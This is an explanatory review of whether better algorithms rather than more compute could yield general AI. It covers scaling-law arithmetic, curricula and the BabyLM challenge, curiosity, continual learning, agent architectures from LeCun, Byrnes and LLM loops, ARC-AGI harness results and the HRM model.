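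Size might explain some of the gap, since larger models need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has perhaps 100 to 150 trillion synapses, and the largest models are thought to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 provides a way to estimate the benefit of closing that difference. It fitted the error of language models with the formula

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

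where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The fitted exponents were about α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between N and D, the parameter term A/Nᵅ is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term B/Dᵝ. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all, so the data term could be 1.82 times larger for the same total error. The amount of data needed would then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

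Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula may not hold so far beyond the models used to fit it, but a factor of ten is far smaller than 100,000. Gwern speculates that very large networks would behave much more like brains if developers trained them on small, varied datasets with unusually large parameter changes at each step. That might change the curve, though Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely".

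The fixed-compute claim also depends on how much computation better sample efficiency requires. The LessWrong writer expects most methods that save data to use more compute. One example is a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, which finds pairs of related documents in a training collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to generate more text. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement gained from 20 times as much original text, but it needed extra computation to find the pairs, train the generator and write the new documents.

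Some methods, however, save both data and compute. In one, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on about 160 million tokens of simple computer-generated patterns that each followed a hidden rule. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Training first on ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. The patterns gave the network a useful starting point, as evolution may do for a baby, but learning 1.6 times faster still leaves most of the gap.

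### Learning in stages

A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones, in the hope that a learner who already knows common words and simple sentences will get more out of a difficult passage. For a language model, developers have to choose a measure of difficulty, such as sentence length or the variety of words, and sort the training text by it.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 100 billion tokens. The better curricula matched randomly ordered training in 18–45% fewer steps. If every step uses the same amount of compute, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 to 1.8. The largest saving, however, was for reaching 99.5% of the random-order model's best score. A strict order from easy to hard lost most of its advantage by the end of training. Starting with a curriculum and then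 switching to random order gave a lasting improvement of up to 3.5%.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested ways of ordering training text that were closer to child development, including one that sorted text by the age at which people usually learn its words. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, and tested one of the other orderings at 1 billion parameters. The orderings made training steadier in the smallest models, but the differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters. The models went through the same phases of learning whatever the order. The supposedly easy text often included computer code and structured data, so even the age-based ordering poorly matched a child's experience.

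A measure based on the model itself can work better. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by how strongly each one influences training. This order beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points with one type of network and 4.62 with another. The researchers caution that the benefit may come from the mechanics of training and have little to do with resemblance to a child's development.

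### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition that tests whether models can learn language from a child-sized amount of text. Its Strict track allows at most 100 million words, and its Strict-Small track 10 million. The organisers' corpus includes speech to children, dialogue, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. In 2025, the latest completed round, the organisers also limited models to about ten passes through the text. They thought that repeating it dozens or hundreds of times was unlike how children learn, and extra passes had favoured teams with more compute in 2024.

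The table uses results from Charpentier and colleagues to compare the top entry in each track, by average score on language tasks, with the organisers' best baseline. A separate score measured how closely the models' behaviour resembled people's.

| Track | Top entry's method | Top entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Recovers hidden words by a diffusion process | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small | Hides the words the model finds hardest to predict | 58.3 | 57.3 |
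| Interaction | Learns from a larger model's scores for its stories | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Multimodal | Combines text and images with a memory | 49.0 | 55.8 |

The baseline in the Strict track was GPT-BERT, which had won the previous year. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. No 2025 entry in that track beat it on the language tasks.

Curricula were the most common approach, but the best methods changed the network's design or its training task. The Strict-Small winner did adapt to the learner, but it concentrated on what was difficult for the model. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition with 18 teams, in which a small model trained with a curriculum won the language-understanding track with a score of 60.99. The win alone doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

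Language models seem able to learn much of grammar from about as much language as a child encounters. Some BabyLM models scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from two similar ones, but they did worse than people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks. Another study at the 2025 workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the ordinary conventions of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

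The fourth round is under way and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The organisers plan to hold its workshop in late October 2026.

### Curiosity

With a curriculum, someone else decides what the learner should study next, but a curious system decides for itself, usually by rewarding itself for learning. The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards surprise. The system predicts what it will observe, and its reward is the size of its error. Such a system can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, because the static never becomes predictable.

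In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. One common version is

reward = e(t − k) − e(t),

where e(t) is the system's average recent error on an activity at time t, and e(t − k) is its average error k steps earlier. Here is how the two rewards compare for three activities, with invented numbers.

| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
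|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a ball (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Stacking blocks (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Watching static (unlearnable) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A system rewarded for surprise will watch static, because static stays unpredictable. Rewarding it for progress, measured as the drop in its prediction error, leads it to stack blocks instead. Once its error on the blocks is falling only from 0.04 to 0.03, the reward is down to 0.01 and the system does better to try something else, so it produces its own curriculum.

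The formula is harder to use than it looks in the table. The system has to recognise which experiences belong to the same activity, or it can't compare errors over time. Random variation can look like progress. Some skills show no improvement for a long time, so a system guided only by recent progress may stop practising them too soon.

The best results so far come from the related idea of rewarding novelty. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, gives points so rarely that ordinary trial and error seldom earns any. DeepMind's Agent57 received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari test, including Montezuma's Revenge. This is good evidence that a form of curiosity lets one learning method handle a wider range of problems. However, DeepMind trained a separate copy on each game, so the result doesn't show that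 learning one game helped with another.

It is less clear that curiosity explains why children learn from so little data. In theory, a learner that chooses the most informative examples can get by with far less data. Gwern objects that children don't seem to choose very well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often explore a new game almost at random, while an adult would be more systematic.

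The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives more weight to a larger set of inborn drives, including hunger, pain and social rewards. He thinks evolution may have contributed mainly by specifying what the brain should find rewarding. The LessWrong writer accepts that this probably helps, but notes that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years tuning those drives. Engineers might rediscover something as simple as curiosity with little effort, but the more specialised drives could take a long search.

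### Learning through a body and from other people

A child affects what it sees. A baby who pushes a cup and sees it fall learns what pushing does. Someone who only watches cups fall may not be able to tell what caused the fall. Other people also adapt to the child. A parent can name the object the child is looking at, or respond immediately to a mistake.

Researchers have tested part of this by training networks on what a child sees and hears. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on frames from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. The network learned to match words with the images that occurred alongside them. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could also recognise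 some objects in unfamiliar pictures.

The result shows that a fairly ordinary network can learn the meanings of many nouns from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of language. But the network received speech as written words, could not move or ask questions, and did not learn to hold a conversation. The recordings also already included some of the benefit of active learning, because the child chose where to look.

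Pandey and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison, using newborn chicks. They raised the chicks in chambers that each contained a single object, and tested whether they could recognise it from new angles. They also built virtual copies of the chambers and trained networks on the views of a simulated chick moving through them. The networks solved the same recognition task from the same kind of experience, so for this one visual skill, deep learning did not need more data than a newborn brain.

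Adding images or interaction has been less successful in BabyLM. None of the multimodal entries beat the organisers' baselines, and an entry described in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* did worse on language-only tests than similar models without images. Ready-made image features may partly explain this, since entrants couldn't train the visual part of the system.

The Interaction track allowed a small model to learn from a larger one. In the organisers' baseline, the student model continued a passage, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the corrections and learned to prefer them to its own attempts. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no submission using interaction outperformed the models in the Strict track.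 For 2026 the organisers merged both tracks into the text-only ones, partly because too few teams had entered.

These experiments only partly test the idea, because a Llama model correcting text is a crude substitute for a parent who shares the child's surroundings. Robots offer a better test of learning through a body, but the results haven't been encouraging. Gwern argues that training on robot data hasn't helped with other kinds of task, while robots have gained a lot from models that learned from text. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves after millions of hours of demonstrations.

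### Learning without forgetting

In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new experience after its main training, and retains both the new knowledge and its old skills. A model that learns a notation within its context does not do this, because the knowledge disappears when the context ends. Developers can train the model further on new examples, but this often causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

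Forgetting happens because skills share the same parameters. For example, a network might have only two parameters, a and b. Its first skill requires a = 1 and works with any value of b. Training on that skill leaves the network at a = 1, b = 0. A second skill requires a + b = 3. Ordinary training on the second skill raises both parameters equally and stops at a = 2, b = 1. The network now has the second skill but has lost the first, even though a = 1, b = 2 would have given it both.

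Replay prevents this by mixing old examples with the new ones. Each time a moves away from 1, errors on the old examples push it back. The method is reliable, but developers must keep the old data and train on it again, and the amount of data and compute needed grows as the model learns more.

Another remedy is to protect the parameters that matter most for old skills. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, trains the network to minimise

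error on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ measures its importance to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, a is important and b is not, so training leaves a close to 1 and moves b to about 2. Over many tasks, though, most parameters become important to something, and the network has little freedom left to learn. Developers can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones for each skill. That prevents forgetting but makes the network larger, and later lessons can't improve the old skills.

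Recent methods make smaller or more selective changes to a model. Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), gave a language model a large bank of memory parameters and updated only the entries most relevant to each new fact. After the model learned new facts this way, its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they taught the same facts by updating the whole model, and by 71% when they used a popular method that adds a small set of trainable parameters.

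Idan Shenfeld and colleagues took a different approach in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They showed a model a demonstration in its context, where it can learn quickly, and used its answers to train a copy that had not seen the demonstration. The copy learned from its own attempts, which kept it closer to its existing behaviour than imitating the demonstration would have. It learned new tasks better than with ordinary training and forgot much less. One model could also learn several skills in succession.

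These results show real progress against forgetting, but they involve a limited number of lessons that researchers selected, whereas a child learns for years from unsorted experience. A lifelong learner would have to decide for itself what to remember, and use old lessons to make new ones easier. The LessWrong writer expects such a system to need much more compute for each experience, because it would have to update its knowledge, replay memories and plan.

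### Has any of this made AI more general?

A more general learner should be able to handle more kinds of problem, or learn a new one faster because of what it already knows. A higher benchmark score does not necessarily show either. Within Atari games, rewarding novelty has helped systems handle more kinds of problem. Large-scale training on varied data has done the most to make learning faster, because it let models learn from information in their context. That method is ordinary scaling and owes little to child development. Curricula have made training somewhat faster, and continual-learning methods have preserved skills that a model already had. A system that combines all of these and learns as broadly as a child has been proposed but not built.

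Byrnes suggests that a fair test would give a general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years to explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read, and then let it practise driving for 30 hours with minimal instruction. He argues that no existing algorithm would become a human-level driver this way. If one could, a company would probably have used it, since this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

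The LessWrong writer agrees that some algorithms are missing but thinks the network's small size is also a major obstacle, because it has to fit on the car's computer. The writer gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system, with about two years of varied driving experience and a few standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person. That system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Byrnes rejects the idea that the obstacle is simply the cost of computing. An algorithm that passed his test on modest hardware would be strong evidence for the claim that today's compute is enough. If one passed only after a huge increase in size, it would still show that machines can learn as a child does, but it would be evidence against that claim.

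## What does an agent architecture add to a trained network?

A trained network turns an input into an output and then stops. To use it for a task with several steps, someone has to supply a goal, keep track of what has happened, choose the next step and notice when a step fails. An agent architecture does this automatically in a loop. Developers can add one to an already trained model, so its benefits are easier to measure than those of child-like learning.

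### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone asks a household robot to make tea in a kitchen it has never seen. The robot first perceives the room by converting camera images into a description that lists a kettle on the counter and several closed cupboards. It then updates its world model, which combines an estimate of the kitchen's current state with knowledge of how actions change that state. The estimate includes things the camera can't see, such as tea in one of the cupboards. The robot also retrieves memories of other kitchens, where the tea was usually near the kettle.

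Next it proposes some actions. It could open the cupboard above the kettle, open the one by the door, or ask the owner. The world model predicts a 60% chance of finding tea above the kettle, a 20% chance by the door, and certainty if the robot asks (all figures here are invented). To evaluate these options, the robot counts searching a cupboard as 10 seconds and bothering the owner as 30. Asking at once therefore counts as 30 seconds. Looking above the kettle, and asking only if that fails, averages 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 seconds. Starting with the cupboard by the door instead averages 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 seconds.

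So the robot opens the cupboard above the kettle and finds only cups. From this it learns that the chance of the tea being by the door has risen to 0.2/0.4, or 50%, which lowers the cost of looking there before asking to 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. That plan had been the worst of the three, but it is now better than asking. The robot also stores the episode to use in the next kitchen. A more lasting kind of learning would change the network's parameters, which raises the problem of continual learning.

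A designer could write a separate program for each of these steps or leave most of them to one large network. The leading proposals differ mainly in this choice and in where the goals come from.

### LeCun's modular design

In a position paper on autonomous machine intelligence, LeCun (2022) proposed a system with a separate module for each main function. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module rates those results. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. For the tea, it might set perception to look for handles and the cost module to penalise spills.

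*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which LeCun wrote with the physicist Anna Dawid, divides the cost module into an intrinsic cost and a critic. The designer fixes the intrinsic cost, which represents basic needs such as avoiding pain or hunger. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs. A robot with a critic can avoid putting a cup on the edge of a table even if it has never seen that cup fall.

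The world model is the most original part. A program that predicted the next camera image in full would have to get the shape of the steam and the grain of the cupboard door right, although neither matters for making tea. LeCun's world model instead predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. His method for training it is called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In simplified form, it works by reducing

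error = distance(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), a, z)),

where x is what the system has observed so far, y is what it observes next, and a is its action. Enc is a network that turns observations into summaries, and Pred is a network that predicts the next summary. The variable z stands for whatever x leaves undecided, such as whether the cupboard contains tea.

The system can easily reach zero prediction error without learning anything if Enc gives every scene the same summary. Developers therefore have to add a training term that rewards varied, informative summaries. They also have to limit how much information z can carry, because otherwise it could contain the answer.

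This training is self-supervised, meaning the next observation serves as the correct answer and nobody has to label anything. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) estimated that a system learning only from rewards gets a few bits of feedback for some of its attempts, one learning from human labels gets 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and one predicting video gets millions. He therefore wants the robot to learn most of what it knows about kitchens by watching, and to use trial and error only for the rest.

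To plan, the actor tries out a sequence of actions in the world model and adds up the predicted costs. Every module is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the total, much as it calculates parameter adjustments in training. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the actor then outputs only the first action of the best sequence. The robot can move its gripper a few centimetres towards the kettle, then look and plan again.

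This works well for reaching towards a kettle, where small adjustments make a plan slightly better or worse. It is less clear how the system would divide "make tea" into finding the kettle, boiling the water and pouring it. LeCun gave that job to the configurator but left open how the configurator would learn to do it, which is a large gap for a claim about general AI.

### What agents with learned world models can do

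Researchers had built simpler agents of this kind before LeCun's paper. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a network that compressed images, a second that predicted how the compressed images would change, and a small controller that chose actions. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most successful descendant of this design. It learns a world model from its own experience, then trains inside that model by simulating sequences of actions and reinforcing those with high predicted rewards.

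DreamerV3 mastered more than 150 varied tasks with one algorithm, according to *ARYA* (2026), a paper that proposes another world-model design. Earlier methods usually needed an expert to retune them for each new kind of problem, so this is evidence that the loop of predicting and evaluating is a general method. But the researchers trained new networks for each task, so a DreamerV3 agent that has mastered one game must learn the next from scratch.

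Meta's V-JEPA 2 follows LeCun's design more closely. Transformer reports that a robot using it moved particular objects on command, though it had not seen them before. V-JEPA 2 had learned about the physical world mainly from a huge collection of video, and then needed only a small amount of robot data. Planning with a world model still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, according to the same report. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims to extend it to longer and more abstract tasks, such as entering a new market.

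These systems show that a learned world model can reduce the trial and error an agent needs. But none of them has done a broad range of cognitive work. Language models have done far more of it without a separate world-model module.

### Byrnes's brain-like design

*Two subsystems*, part of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI (last revised in January 2026), divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the hippocampus, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at birth and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts specified by the genome and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

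In Byrnes's picture, the desire to make tea is learned rather than innate. The steering subsystem rewards things like relieving thirst and pleasing a friend, and the learning subsystem learns that making tea leads to both. When a person thinks about opening a cupboard, one learned part of the brain generates the thought and another predicts what rewards would follow. The steering subsystem uses those predictions to approve or reject the thought. The person acts on the thought if it is approved and otherwise moves on to the next idea.

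The steering subsystem has no concept of tea, because concepts are in the part that learns. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that runs from birds. An expanding dark shape overhead often means an attack, but the genome can't connect the mouse's visual cortex to its escape reflex, because it can't specify in advance which neurons will learn to recognise the shape. The mouse therefore has a second, simpler visual system in its brainstem. Byrnes would give an artificial mind two sensory systems for the same reason.

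Byrnes thinks an artificial steering subsystem would need only some of the human drives. Curiosity is probably essential early in training, though an experienced system could seek information once it had learned that information is useful. But curiosity might not be enough, because a system with no other interests could spend forever studying patterns in clouds and ignore people and technology. Newborn babies seem to have a mechanism that directs their attention to faces and speech, and he expects a machine to need something similar. He is unsure about both drives and says there may be others he hasn't thought of.

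This resembles LeCun's design, despite the different vocabulary. Both have a learned model of the world, a fixed source of motives, and a trained component that predicts whether a plan will satisfy those motives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related 2016 proposal that evolution gave different areas of the cortex their own training signals.

But Byrnes doesn't have an algorithm that a programmer could run. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he describes the brain as using a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes DreamerV3. The steering subsystem would be useless without that algorithm. Byrnes also points out that the front part of the brain, most of which learns from scratch, takes up 87% of brain volume in people, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible intelligence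 needs a massively enlarged learning subsystem. If that is right, the loop and the drives are necessary, but the learning algorithm inside them is still the difficult part.

### Language models in a loop

A third approach builds the agent around a trained language model. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, prompted a model to divide the user's goal into subgoals and choose an action for each, such as a web search. It then prompted the model to judge whether the action had succeeded, and either tried again or moved on. It saved earlier steps as text files and searched them for passages relevant to the current step.

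Seth Herd, who spent about twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, made the case for such agents in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. A person using an ordinary chatbot sets the goal, judges each answer and decides what to try next, which psychologists call executive function. Herd argued that a fairly simple program could do this instead, by calling the model with different instructions. The program could also supply episodic memory, the ability to recall particular past events.

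His main claim is that these additions strengthen each other. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. Executive function lets it identify which part of the task was difficult. If the checkout failed, it can retrieve memories of earlier orders from similar websites. If the search found no hairbrush, it can retrieve memories of people calling a hairbrush something else. Identifying the problem first helps the agent recall more useful episodes, which then help it solve the problem.

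Modest additions could have a large effect on long tasks because small changes in the error rate per step compound. If making tea takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A checking routine that catches and corrects half the errors raises the success rate to 36% (0.95²⁰). If memory then prevents half of the remaining errors, the success rate rises to 60% (0.975²⁰). The benefit is smaller when errors have a common cause, because a model that gets something wrong about a kettle will probably get it wrong again when checking its own work.

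AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or wandered away from its goal. Herd expected further programming to help, but he warned that calling a large model repeatedly takes time and money, and that ordinary development of large models might overtake this approach. To some extent it has. He wrote that a language model alone had to make a decision in a single pass through the network and couldn't stop to think. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so much of the executive function he wanted to add is now inside the model.

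The table compares the three designs.

| | LeCun | Byrnes | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts results with | A separate network that predicts abstract summaries | A model learned by the cortex | The language model, in words or code |
| Gets its goals from | Fixed costs, adjusted for the task | Innate drives | The user's instructions |
| Evaluates plans with | Fixed costs and a trained critic | Innate drives and learned predictions of reward | Further calls to a language model |
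| Remembers with | A short-term memory module | The learning subsystem | The model's context and stored text |
| Progress so far | Researchers have built some parts | Lacks its central algorithm | In wide use |

### Measuring the gain without retraining

Developers can measure how much software adds to a trained model by running the same model with different software. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They considered five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work), methods of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating extra data. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. For most, it was more than a fivefold increase, and for some, more than twentyfold.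 Techniques that required further training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

Those figures support the fixed-compute claim less strongly than they appear to. Multiplying them together would be a mistake because different techniques helped with different tasks. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own. And a 2023 figure may not hold for a current model, which may already do by itself what the technique once made possible.

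A later example shows in detail where such gains come from. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built around three commercial models. It generates up to 29 answers to each grid puzzle. Eight come from models that read the grid as text, ten from models that look at a picture of it, and eleven from models that write a program to transform it. If the early answers agree, the system stops to save money. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning together and each choose two answers. A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one, and the system submits the two answers with the most points as its two permitted guesses.

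In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for this system on ARC-AGI-2, the highest at the time. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9%. Nobody had retrained any of the models, so the extra 20 points came from the surrounding system and the use of several models. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone, although Land thinks failed calls to OpenAI's servers roughly doubled the bill.

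The system also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, although it had no exposure to those puzzles during development. This shows the method wasn't fitted to one set of puzzles, but both sets use the same format.

Most of the improvement seems to come from trying many different approaches. The public puzzles require 167 answers. At least one of the system's attempts was right for 144 of them, and the final system got 128 right. The judges got seven more answers right than a simple majority vote would have. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges picked the only correct attempt. They could also combine ideas from failed attempts into a new answer, but this added only one correct answer.

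Those results don't show the compounding that Herd predicted, though they don't rule it out. A full run cost about $2,400, so Land could not afford to remove the parts one at a time and test every combination. The system also covers only part of the loop. It proposes and evaluates answers, but it doesn't explore an environment or remember one puzzle while solving the next.

Land found that telling the models to follow a fixed reasoning procedure, or to refine an answer repeatedly, made the system worse. Both instructions made the attempts more alike. This seems to fit Sutton's view that prescribed ways of thinking get in the way of capable models, though Land's choice of text, pictures and code was also a human design that helped.

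### GPT-6 Astra and the value of memory

ARC-AGI-3 tests the full loop, because its games come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses that handled memory differently. With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses older material when the record gets long.

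| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, better memory raised the score by 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with OpenAI's harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On games Astra solved with both, OpenAI's harness used 49% fewer tokens, since a system that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

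The model mattered at least as much. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so changing only the model raised the best score by 55 points. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison mixes the effects of the model and the harness, so it doesn't show how well Sol would have done with better memory. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with this kind of context management, in which case the standard harness removed something Astra depended on.

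Astra's notes are the newest evidence on learned world models. The model recorded each game's objects and rules in its own shorthand, which it used to plan several moves ahead. In a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, it could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

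LeCun wanted a world model for the same purposes, but nobody had built one into Astra as a separate module. This supports the view that agents need to model the consequences of their actions, but counts against the view that language models need a new architecture to do so.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. With OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. But the measure counts only practice within the game, and Astra's training had given it far more experience of other things than any person has.

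### Could a better loop produce general AI?

Each of these gains starts from a model that a developer trained at enormous expense. A loop can make fuller use of what the model has learned, but even good selection usually fails when no attempt is correct. For 23 of Land's 167 answers, none of the attempts was right, and the judges rescued only one of those. All 29 attempts failed on a puzzle in which particles move from the back to the nose of spaceship-like shapes, so extra judges would have had no correct answer to choose. Designs that let an agent practise and change its parameters might escape this limit, but today's language-model agents mostly don't do this.

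Agent architectures depend on large models, but this is compatible with the fixed-compute claim, since an existing model may already be a sufficient base. If someone wrote a harness that turned such a model into general AI, the claim would be true no matter how much compute the original training used. The dependence is a more serious problem for people who expect a child-like learner to reach general AI with little data or on a single gaming computer.

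Running an agent also takes computing power, which a comparison that holds only training compute fixed can leave out. Much of the accuracy of Land's system came from repeated attempts. A developer who runs a model 29 times instead of once has improved the software but also used more hardware, so better algorithms don't account for the whole gain. Still, Astra's lower costs show that a better loop doesn't always need more computation. The fixed-compute claim limits only training, so high running costs wouldn't refute it, though they could delay such a system from replacing much human work.

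It is harder to tell whether the gains would carry over to unfamiliar work. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a player can always find out exactly what an action did. A restaurant manager may wait months to learn whether a new menu was a mistake, and may never know why. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is general AI.

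Defenders can reply that OpenAI's context management is a general tool that was not designed around the puzzles, and that every long job requires some form of memory. This defence is stronger for memory than for elaborate judging systems. Land expects the advantage of a fixed ensemble over its best single model to shrink as models improve, and he reports that models released after he submitted his system in December 2025 have already narrowed the gap. If most harnesses lose their advantage in this way, they provide abilities earlier that the next model would have had anyway. That would still support the main-driver claim if the next model's improvement also came from algorithms, but not if it came mainly from a larger training run.

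Even Herd thought in 2023 that adding executive function and memory to the language models of the time would probably not be enough to produce an AI capable of threatening humanity, though he expected it to speed up progress. Both the models and the agent loops built around them have improved greatly since then, so it is hard to say how much closer to such an AI further improvements in either alone could bring us.

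## Have small models with new designs matched large ones?

A small network that was trained with little compute and reasoned as well as a large one would support the fixed-compute claim more directly than an agent loop built around a large model. Since 2025, several tiny networks have outscored much larger language models on ARC-AGI-1, and their developers often credit a new design.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

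A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. To reason for longer, a language model writes out intermediate steps as text and then processes that text. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a network that repeats its calculations internally instead. The model, HRM, comes from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and has 27 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek R1.

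HRM has two modules, each a small transformer. The fast one is meant to work out details and the slow one to hold the overall plan. Each keeps its current results in a list of numbers called a state. If x is the puzzle, one cycle is

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, x), repeated several times;
slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), once.

In the experiments, the fast module ran twice for each run of the slow one, and HRM completed two such cycles before producing an answer. It then continued from the states it had reached and produced another answer, giving up to 16 answers in all. During training, the computer checked each answer and then adjusted the parameters. Because HRM reuses its layers, it can do as many successive calculations as a network with 384 layers.

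Wang and colleagues trained a separate HRM for each kind of puzzle. With 1,000 training examples, HRM solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. The language models they tested solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

HRM's training data for ARC included the worked examples from the puzzles used in the evaluation, but not the answers to those puzzles. The researchers also made about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring its grids. HRM answered every copy, and its two most common answers became its two permitted guesses. For each new grid, HRM received the grid and a code identifying the puzzle, without the worked examples. It had learned during training which rule went with each code.

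### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the first score impressive for such a small model, and noted that a model fitted too closely to the public puzzles might have dropped to 10% or less. It did not regard the second score as meaningful progress.

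The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about 5 percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM used more compute than the transformer, which might account for some of the drop. So the two-speed design HRM is named for contributed little to its score.

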